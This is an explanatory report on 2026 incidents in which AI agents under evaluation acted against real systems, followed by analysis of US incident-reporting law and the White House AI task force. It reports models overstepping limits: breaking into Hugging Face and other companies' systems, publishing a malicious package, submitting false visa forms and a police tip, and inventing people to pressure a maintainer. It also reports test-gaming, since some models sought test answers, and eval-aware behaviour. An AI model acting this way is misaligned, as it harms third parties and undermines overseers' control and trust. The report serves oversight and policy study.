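Anthropic's most drastic change was to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Rijo, the company must confirm that its new monitoring tooling reliably catches such behaviour before it restores access. The headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) gives a broader condition, that Anthropic must be able to guarantee control of its agents. Monitoring tooling could meet Rijo's condition, but nobody knows how to fully guarantee control of agents, so the cut-off could last for years if that were the real condition.

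The change would have prevented the visa applications if they came from an evaluation, as the State Department official's phrase "testing model" suggests. Whether it would have prevented the tip is less clear. Inventing tasks on random pages could be a way to test Haiku or to produce material for later tests or training. Anthropic might count the latter as internal use, and the cut-off as reported applies to evaluations. It is similarly unclear whether the cut-off covers reinforcement learning environments with internet access.

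A milder measure would have been to let models read the live web but not submit anything. This would have stopped the tip and the visa forms, but not the query to the paid database, which only involved reading. It also would not prevent some attacks on servers, which require only a page request. Given the range of behaviour in the report, a complete cut-off is safer until the monitoring is shown to work.

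With copies of websites, Anthropic can no longer observe some of the behaviour it most needs to know about, because the copies contain only the flaws and dead ends that their builders put in. The builders would probably not have included a university server with that particular flaw or a website for murder tips. The models encountered both because the real web is full of pages that no tester planned for, and customers' agents will keep encountering such pages.

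Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the stated purpose was wrong. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest in the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose.

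If Claude behaves similarly, tests on closed copies may make it look more reckless than it is with customers, particularly if an artificial website leads it to guess that only finishing the task counts. That error would be on the safe side. But these were OpenAI's models, and a different model might be more careful when it suspects a test. Offline results would then be falsely reassuring.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that Anthropic publishes with a new model. Reviewers using tools that read the model's internal state concluded that, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for the older Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little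 or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. So the cut-off probably makes Anthropic's tests less realistic, but nobody outside the company can say by how much, or whether the results now look too good or too bad.

Using real websites does not fully solve this problem either. The Philadelphia page was real, but no user had asked for the task, so it is hard to know how well Haiku's behaviour there predicts its behaviour for a person who wants something done.

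As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Anthropic had restored live access. It had published the system card for Mythos 5.2 by 12 November, about a month after announcing the cut-off, so the cut-off had not stopped it from finishing that model's evaluations. Those evaluations may have run on copies, or before October.

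## Earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests

The visa applications became public nine days after a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Hawley on developers whose systems cause damage: "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

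Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had each disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had acted against real organisations.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test, which they had inferred Hugging Face might hold.

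The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI's own systems, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. They also used four accounts on other public services. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes several agents coordinating the attack over days on an unauthorised message board.

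About a week after the disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell cited it at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing and said the federal government must take the lead in testing frontier models. On 6 August, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) argued that the same acts would be a felony if a human committed them.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next. It notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after the discovery, compared with the nine days it took to notify the Philadelphia police in the autumn. By the time it published on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations. Neither had noticed anything, although the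 earliest incidents dated to April.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs, six of which involved break-ins to real systems. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave it access.

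In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. Mythos 5 then got into a database belonging to one of those firms. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application after losing contact with its assigned target.

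Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate combines many models and tasks. A British test soon produced a much higher rate.

### The British report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an account of its own incident on 4 August. On 28 July, its security team had noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut down every run of the evaluation within an hour of the alert. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools.

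AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The most serious case involved an open-source project. An agent submitted malicious code to it and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

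Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in about a fifth of its runs on this one exercise. A faulty prompt may partly explain this, since in some runs it led the agent to believe it could not solve the task while staying within scope. It cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI was also unsure when, if ever, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

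### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model. It reasoned that the models had been told they had no internet access and so "arguably reasonably" treated real systems as part of the exercise. It also found it somewhat reassuring that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it identified its target as real.

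By 31 August Anthropic was blaming the incidents on two faults in the models as well as on the operational failure. On 9 September it described those faults in full as "biased reasoning" about whether the internet was real and "recklessness" in pursuit of a task. It withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, because it had based that claim on what they had written. It also reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine in January and read one person's private information.

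Further testing also undermined the reassuring result from the newest model. Anthropic replayed that run many times from the point where the model had backed off, letting it take up to ten more actions each time. It backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. The original outcome may have been luck, though a model with a small chance of stopping at each step could still stop eventually.

The misconfiguration remains part of the explanation, since Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. But it has changed its view of how a well-behaved model would have acted once the seal had failed.

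### Evidence for biased reasoning

The best evidence comes from the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic showed the output the model had received, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model and asked whether each piece came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the output real. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs that the system was real in about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller, at 66% against 31%, where the internal research model had deliberated about the same question.

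This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies saw none of the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. A model that had been told this could reasonably interpret the same evidence differently from one that had not.

In another experiment, Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure later fell to almost zero, even as the model saw more signs that the internet was real. The false statement had been in the prompt from the start, so it can't account for the fall. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when told that its operators would not read the answer.

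Anthropic also examined the model with tools that translate its internal activity into words. At 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, one tool produced a reading like "this is real". But the tool can produce made-up readings, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was misleading anyone. The other results are also limited, because the answers changed with the wording of the questions and AI graders did most of the scoring, which people could only partly check.

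Opus 4.7 does not fit the pattern. It recognised that the company was real and assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

### Evidence for recklessness

To test for recklessness, Anthropic edited the transcripts and observed what the models did next. When it strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using the original route only when a line explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

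So Mythos 5 would stop an attack because its target was real, but only when it was nearly certain of that. A careful person would not attack at all without being nearly certain that the target was fake.

A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which Opus 4.7 acted against the company from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. More proof that the company was real made no difference.

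Mythos 5 was more likely to stop when the instruction was recent. When Anthropic reminded the model of the permitted targets immediately before its next step, it stopped 90% of the time. When the model had taken three steps since the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues because it has already been continuing.

These replays start in the middle of an attack, so they may exaggerate how readily a model would begin one. Tests built from scratch partly avoid this problem. In simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But an automated opponent was trying to provoke bad behaviour in those tests. The newer models also did severe harm only when they had correctly concluded that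 the setting was fake.

Anthropic could not find a single cause in training, but it regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One version had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it. A later experiment suggested that more training on tasks with legitimate obstacles substantially reduces biased reasoning.

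### METR's investigation

Most of this is Anthropic's analysis of its own models. The September explanation is less flattering to the company than the July one, which is some reason to believe it. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that outsiders could check that case, but they depend on METR for the rest.

METR's investigation was to cover all four incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic had examined only briefly. METR could also review transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If the initial eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. As of early December, METR had not published a report on the incidents, and neither METR nor Anthropic had said publicly whether they had extended the agreement.

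METR has published other work on Anthropic that is easy to confuse with this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much wider access but concerns the speed of AI research. AISI said it intended to have METR review the British incident. Anthropic's own study of that incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out on 23 October alongside a separate AISI report, two weeks after the visa disclosure.

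### What carries over to filling in a form

Anthropic wrote in September that the behaviour was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The visa applications and the police tip don't refute this, since both came from Anthropic's own exercises and did far less damage. But other findings in the same assessment suggest that the underlying tendencies extend beyond hacking.

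The most relevant incident comes from training on mock websites. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it on the grounds that the site was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. Elsewhere in training, the model submitted invented personal or financial details on application forms and gave the same excuse. The sites were mock-ups, so nobody was harmed, but the same habit on a live site would produce something very like the visa applications. The model behind those applications has not been named, so Mythos 5's rate is weak evidence of how often that model would do this. Anthropic says it has since fixed or removed many of the tasks.

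The closest parallel to the visa applications is in two incidents where the model's task was blocked. The internal research model looked elsewhere after its target shut down automatically. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to quit did not work. If a practice form did fail before the visa applications, the model was in a similar position. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to quit and a working way to do it, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. A form-filling test could offer the same option. This would not have helped in Philadelphia, where nothing was blocking the model.

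Other parts of the explanation apply only to the hacking tests. Those models had been told to break into something and mistook the target, whereas nobody has suggested that the visa model's task involved deceiving a government. The missing safeguards don't explain the visa applications either. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July, but they detect hacking, which a false visa application doesn't involve.

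In August, Anthropic drew up rules for cybersecurity evaluations that would also have suited a form-filling test. Under the rules, testers should confirm that a task is solvable and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). Anthropic published the rules on 31 August, the same month its test model sent the State Department 19 forms.

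## The task force's demand that AI companies report incidents

The Super Intelligence Force was five days old when Anthropic contacted it on Friday 9 October, and it had not yet held an official meeting or adopted a charter. Its leaders still issued a statement that day, telling Anthropic how to make amends and telling all other AI companies to report incidents too. Curi and colleagues presented the statement as a break with an approach to AI regulation that had been "voluntary at least in name". Legally, it was a break only if ignoring the statement would be illegal.

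### How the task force came about

The idea for the task force dates from a White House lunch on 29 September, where Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested that day that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He also said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he announced the force the following Sunday, 4 October.

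It is unclear what legal instrument, if any, created the task force. Its leaders wrote in the 9 October statement only that Trump had "established" it. The White House issued an executive order alongside the accord, but The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes the order as one to rebrand AI across federal agencies.

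A president can ask officials to work together without signing anything, but a group formed that way can use only the powers that its members hold in their own offices or that the president can lawfully delegate to it. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a similar body, President Reagan's Task Force on Regulatory Relief, was not an agency under the public records law because it had no substantial authority independent of the president. That case was about access to documents, so it does not settle what the new task force can demand of companies, but it shows that a White House task force can include very senior people and still have little legal power.

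The four leaders' own offices therefore matter a good deal.

| Leader | Office | Power over an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies and their budgets, but cannot regulate or fine companies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Leads a commission that can demand written reports from companies and sue them over unfair or deceptive practices |
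| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Manages personnel policy for the federal workforce, with no authority over private companies |
| Emil Michael | Defence undersecretary for research and engineering | Influences which technology the military develops and buys, which matters only to companies that want its business |

Accounts of their ranks differ. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says Clayton and Ferguson head the group. Curi and colleagues call Ferguson, Kupor and Michael co-chairs, while Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, calls Clayton the chair and Michael a vice chair.

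Of the four, only Ferguson leads an agency with a general power to investigate and sue companies, and he needs the commission's vote to use it. None of them runs the Commerce Department, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, or the Justice Department, which prosecutes federal crimes.

The leaders had seemed unlikely to impose a new duty on the industry. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes two camps in the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had quietly encouraged some oversight. Michael and the presidential adviser David Sacks were wary of rules that might slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. In an interview published three days before the statement, Kupor told Curi that the worst approach would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory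 scheme on it. He thought the task force might eventually recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

The 9 October statement can be reconciled with Kupor's view because it contains no definitions or thresholds that could go out of date. But companies cannot tell from it what they have to do.

### Which document is the "Trump AI directive"?

The "directive" in the headline of Gold's 13 October article, "Trump AI directive sparks questions", is the task force's 9 October statement to AI companies, not whatever created the task force. Gold begins with the task force telling AI companies to report and fix rogue behaviour, and the article's summary line calls this the task force's first "action", prompted by the visa applications. The statement came from the task force's leaders, who gave it to Axios, though the word "directive" may suggest a formal order from the president.

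The warning quoted in Stan's article of 16 October is almost certainly the 9 October statement rather than a second document, because the two match word for word. The article does say, however, that the leaders sent the warning to AI companies "this week".

### What the statement asks for

Curi and colleagues print the statement's six short paragraphs in full. In the first, the leaders say Anthropic had told the task force that the company had discovered the incidents in late September, that they were over, and that nothing similar was going on. The leaders do not claim to have checked this. Anthropic was still searching its transcripts at the time, so it could only have meant that it knew of no similar activity.

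The second paragraph concerns Anthropic alone. The task force expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", along with "remediation services" for the affected organisations and any Americans who had been harmed. That term fits a data breach, after which companies often pay for credit monitoring, better than it fits 20 visa forms that nobody processed. If the forms contained a real person's details, Anthropic could help the State Department find and delete them, but otherwise there was little to repair.

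Full transparency to the public was a more substantial demand, and Anthropic arguably did not meet it. Its report, published the same day, omitted the names of nearly all the affected organisations, partly at their request. If the task force meant "full" literally, Anthropic would have had to override those requests. A reporting rule would normally specify which details a company may withhold and for how long.

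In the third paragraph, the leaders addressed the whole industry, writing that SI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then act quickly to remedy "any and all harm". They also expected companies to work with the affected systems to prevent similar incidents. They justified this by citing the government's responsibility to protect its systems and national security, and said that Anthropic's disclosure showed why Trump had created the task force and "secured a memorandum of understanding" (their name for the September accord) with the leading labs.

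The fourth paragraph says that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" and calls it "a critical national security obligation". It then lists what the leaders expected of "Anthropic and all companies", adding full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement to the earlier demands. The fifth warns that the task force will not tolerate late notification, inadequate repairs or a failure to take responsibility. The last says that innovation is no excuse for compromising national security.

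The wording is cautious for a text that people have called a mandate. The leaders used "must" once, about companies disclosing and remedying incidents, and "expect" four times. They told companies to "honor their obligations" without naming a law, regulation or executive order that created any. The only document they mentioned was the accord.

### What the statement leaves undefined

A company trying to comply would soon run into gaps.

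| Question | Wording in the statement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies? | "SI companies", "all companies" | Whether this covers only developers of leading models or also businesses that build products on them |
| What is an incident? | "incidents involving their models" | Whether there has to be harm, or access to someone else's system |
| How soon? | "immediately" | Whether the clock starts at the event, its detection or its confirmation |
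| To which office? | None named | Who in government receives the report, and in what form |
| What remedy? | "any and all harm" | Who assesses the harm and who pays |
| What penalty? | "will not be tolerated" | Whether there is any penalty at all |

The first two gaps could make the demand very broad. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so an "SI company" could be a small firm that sells a scheduling agent built on somebody else's model. Taken literally, "incidents involving their models" also includes crimes that customers commit with a model and tests that other people run. In the British incident in July, the UK AI Security Institute ran the test with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so on that reading both companies would have had to report it to Washington.

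A narrower reading is more plausible, since Gold describes the demand as covering "rogue behavior", which would leave out ordinary crime. But it would still be unclear whether the demand covers mild cases, such as Claude's use of a link-shortening service to get around a limit that Anthropic had set.

The meaning of "immediately" matters just as much. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip 81 days after the model sent it and nine days after detecting it. If the reporting period starts at the event, no company can comply unless it monitors its agents as they work. If it starts at detection, Anthropic was nine days late. If it starts once the company has confirmed what happened, Anthropic may have been on time.

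The missing office is a smaller problem for a company like Anthropic, which could reach the White House directly, than for a smaller company, which would not have known whom to call. According to Stan, Michael had the job of building a reporting system for the labs a week after the statement, so the task force had made reporting compulsory before it had one.

Curi and colleagues noted on the day itself that the statement "did not make clear what enforcement mechanisms or penalties would look like". The accord had already drawn this complaint. Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism and that developers' liability is hard to assess without concrete rules. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that the only way to reduce AI's harms was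 through "robust legal liability", regulation and a change to the race between developers.

Officials said little publicly over the next week to answer the question. Clayton told CNBC on 16 October that the task force's first official meeting had been "very good" and had built on the accord. According to Stan, who cites a Bloomberg report of a White House account, participants did not discuss any new laws or rules. The meeting would have been an obvious time to start on a formal rule if the administration had believed the demand needed one.

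### The September accord

The task force named no law, so the accord is the only thing in its statement that could be the source of the companies' "obligations". Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and traces it to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch on 29 September. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped gather support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text, according to two people who spoke to Politico.

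Trump signed the accord along with Zuckerberg, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes the accord as under 400 words long, with four substantive points. Companies promise "robust internal controls" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure that their models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways". According to Rugaber and colleagues, companies also commit to having an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board evaluate the reports from internal and external auditors. The accord sets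 no penalties and originally had no timetable.

None of these points requires a company to report incidents to anyone outside it. The only reports the accord requires go from auditors to the company's own directors, so the company could keep a damning report from both the government and the people affected without breaking its promise.

The promise about hacking is more relevant to what Anthropic's models had done. Duball quotes a version that also covers models that "access technical systems", which might include submitting a form on a government website. But the models sent the visa applications and the homicide tip before the accord existed, so sending them could not have broken the promise.

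The accord also appears not to be legally binding on its signatories. Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase normally used for promises that a court would not enforce. He also called it "almost like a constitution", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, but the text is more modest. It states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which suggests that they are not yet law. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". Even if a court treated it as a contract, it could not bind Microsoft, Amazon or the many smaller companies that never signed, although the task force addressed its statement to all of them.

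On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord's promises, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also "aim to" have had a board committee meet to review compliance. None of the reported milestones covers reporting incidents to the government. They also show that little of the accord was in operation on 9 October, since the companies still had almost three months to hire the auditors whose reports it depends on.

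### Could the statement create a legal duty?

The case against the task force starts with the rule that a president's orders must be authorized by an act of Congress or by the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Court ruled that Truman had neither source of authority, despite the government's argument that a strike would endanger national defence. A reporting duty is far milder than a seizure, but it also needs a source of authority, and calling it "a critical national security obligation" does not supply one.

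Congress often gives agencies the power to make rules, and an agency could use that power to create a reporting duty. It would identify the statute it relied on, publish a draft and usually take public comments before adopting a final text. Agencies can adopt some rules without comments, including those on military and foreign affairs, but they still need a statute. The task force took none of these steps, and its statement resembles a policy statement, in which officials announce how they intend to act without changing what the law requires of anyone else.

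The Paperwork Reduction Act creates a further difficulty. It generally requires a federal body that wants the same information from ten or more people or companies to get approval from the White House budget office and print an approval number on its request. If the body doesn't, the government cannot penalise anyone for failing to respond. The Director of National Intelligence might try to use the act's exceptions for some law enforcement and intelligence work, but a standing demand that an entire industry report its mistakes looks much more like ordinary regulation than like an intelligence operation.

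Members of Congress questioned the administration's authority over AI companies even before the task force existed. At a hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, whether the government could compel the next leading lab to come forward under a supposedly voluntary framework. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework. He described what might happen to a company that refused, but did not show that it had a duty to agree.

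In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that called on governments to require leading developers to disclose "results, risks, and incidents" on an ongoing basis. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to challenge the task force's statement in court, and another company would probably have to wait until the government tried to punish someone before it could bring a challenge. The statement's legal force may go untested for a long time.

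A court would be unlikely to treat the statement on its own as binding. A company that did nothing in response would not have broken the law for that reason alone, although another law might already have required it to report.

### Other ways to put pressure on companies

The government can still penalize companies that don't report incidents, because it has several powers over AI companies that do not depend on the task force. It had used some of them against Anthropic that year.

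Export controls are the most forceful option. The June letter to Anthropic was what officials call an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. Kessler told the July hearing that such a letter does not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications receive. These letters are also hard for companies to fight in court, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. Anthropic needed about two and a half weeks of negotiations to get the June restriction partly reversed, according to S&P Global.

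But an export control is a poor penalty for failing to report. Kessler said the June letter rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and reporting a false police tip a week late does not make a model more dangerous to export. The government would have to argue that the late report showed the company could not control its model. That argument might be persuasive after a serious break-in, but not after a form that went to spam. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. The task force's statement applied to everyone, but his objection still holds if the government enforces that statement through private letters.

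The government can also use its position as a customer to pressure AI companies, as when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label could hardly be used to threaten Anthropic again, since the company already had it, but the threat is stronger against companies that still want military contracts. The August ruling against one version of the label suggests that a court may intervene if a company can show that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

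A less dramatic and more reliable method is for the government to write a reporting duty into its contracts. A standard clause in defence contracts already requires contractors to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. That clause covers attacks on the contractor's own systems, so it would not have applied to a model that sent forms to the State Department, but the Pentagon could write one that would. Such a duty would be enforceable because the company had agreed to it, but it would not apply to companies that do no business with the government.

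According to TechRadar, Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The threat was meant to make Anthropic accept the military's terms, but the act also lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The task force did not mention the act, but Trump could use it to order companies to report incidents, as long as Congress keeps it in force.

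The FTC's power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act comes closest to what the task force asked for. The commission can order a company to answer questions in writing even if it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. It did this in January 2024, asking Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies about their investments and partnerships, and again in September 2025, asking seven companies about companion chatbots. An order about agent incidents would be a natural next step, but the commission would have to vote for it and name the companies. The fine for ignoring such an order is small for companies this large, though a court can also order them to comply.

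The commission can also sue a company that deceives consumers, which could give the accord some legal force. A company that publicly promises to keep its models from hacking other systems, and then doesn't try, may have misled its customers. The FTC has long brought such cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. But the accord contains no promise to report incidents, so a company that kept quiet about one would not be breaking it.

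It is hard to tell whether Ferguson's place on the task force makes such a case more likely. On 29 September, Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. As Duball noticed, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Five days later, he made Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, one of the task force's leaders.

Kupor and other officials put more faith in securities law. They told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to a company's board have legal consequences that rival government oversight. Their reasoning is presumably that directors who have read that their controls are failing risk a fraud case if they tell investors that all is well. This is a real incentive, and it mattered to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. But securities law protects investors, and a false tip to the police in Philadelphia might never affect a company's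 share price, in which case the law would give the company no reason to disclose it.

Anthropic evidently takes the government's wider powers seriously. Rahman reports that the company warned in its share filing, 17 days after the statement, that its political positions could lead government bodies to target it selectively through investigations, enforcement and licensing restrictions. Anthropic had already experienced at least one of these measures.

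All of these methods are limited because officials have to know about an incident before they can punish anyone for hiding it. The State Department apparently did not notice 20 false applications in its own database. The task force told companies to disclose incidents but did not tell them to look for any. A company that never searches its transcripts will seldom have anything to report, so it is less likely to be penalized for late notification than one that searches, finds an incident and takes nine days to call the police.

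## What existing law required, and who is liable

Merken and Scarcella (2026) surveyed US disclosure law for Reuters in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, three weeks before the task force told companies that reporting was "not optional". They found that no single federal law dealt specifically with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers generally did not have to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm.

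Some general laws can still require disclosure, but none of those Merken and Scarcella list fits the visa applications. Public companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but Anthropic was not publicly traded at the time. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, but the test model entered data into a government database, and no one has reported that it took any out. Merken and Scarcella also mention a bill in Congress that would require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Until Congress passes a law of this kind, only a few states and the European Union have reporting laws written for AI developers.

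### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC. It was in force in May and August, and Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a "frontier developer" to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

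A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, such as Anthropic, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty does not apply to them.

The law covers only frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the test model qualifies, because the company has not named it. 杨's summary calls it "non-frontier", but that probably refers to its abilities rather than the amount of computation used to train it. If the model did qualify, the applications would also have to match one of four kinds of critical safety incident.

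| Kind of incident under SB 53 | Do the visa applications match? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or removes them, and this causes death or injury | No. Nobody has reported any interference with the weights |
| A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm | No. This requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
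| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No. Even if submitting the forms counts as loss of control, it injured nobody |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No. The false answers went to the State Department, and there is no report that the model hid them from Anthropic |

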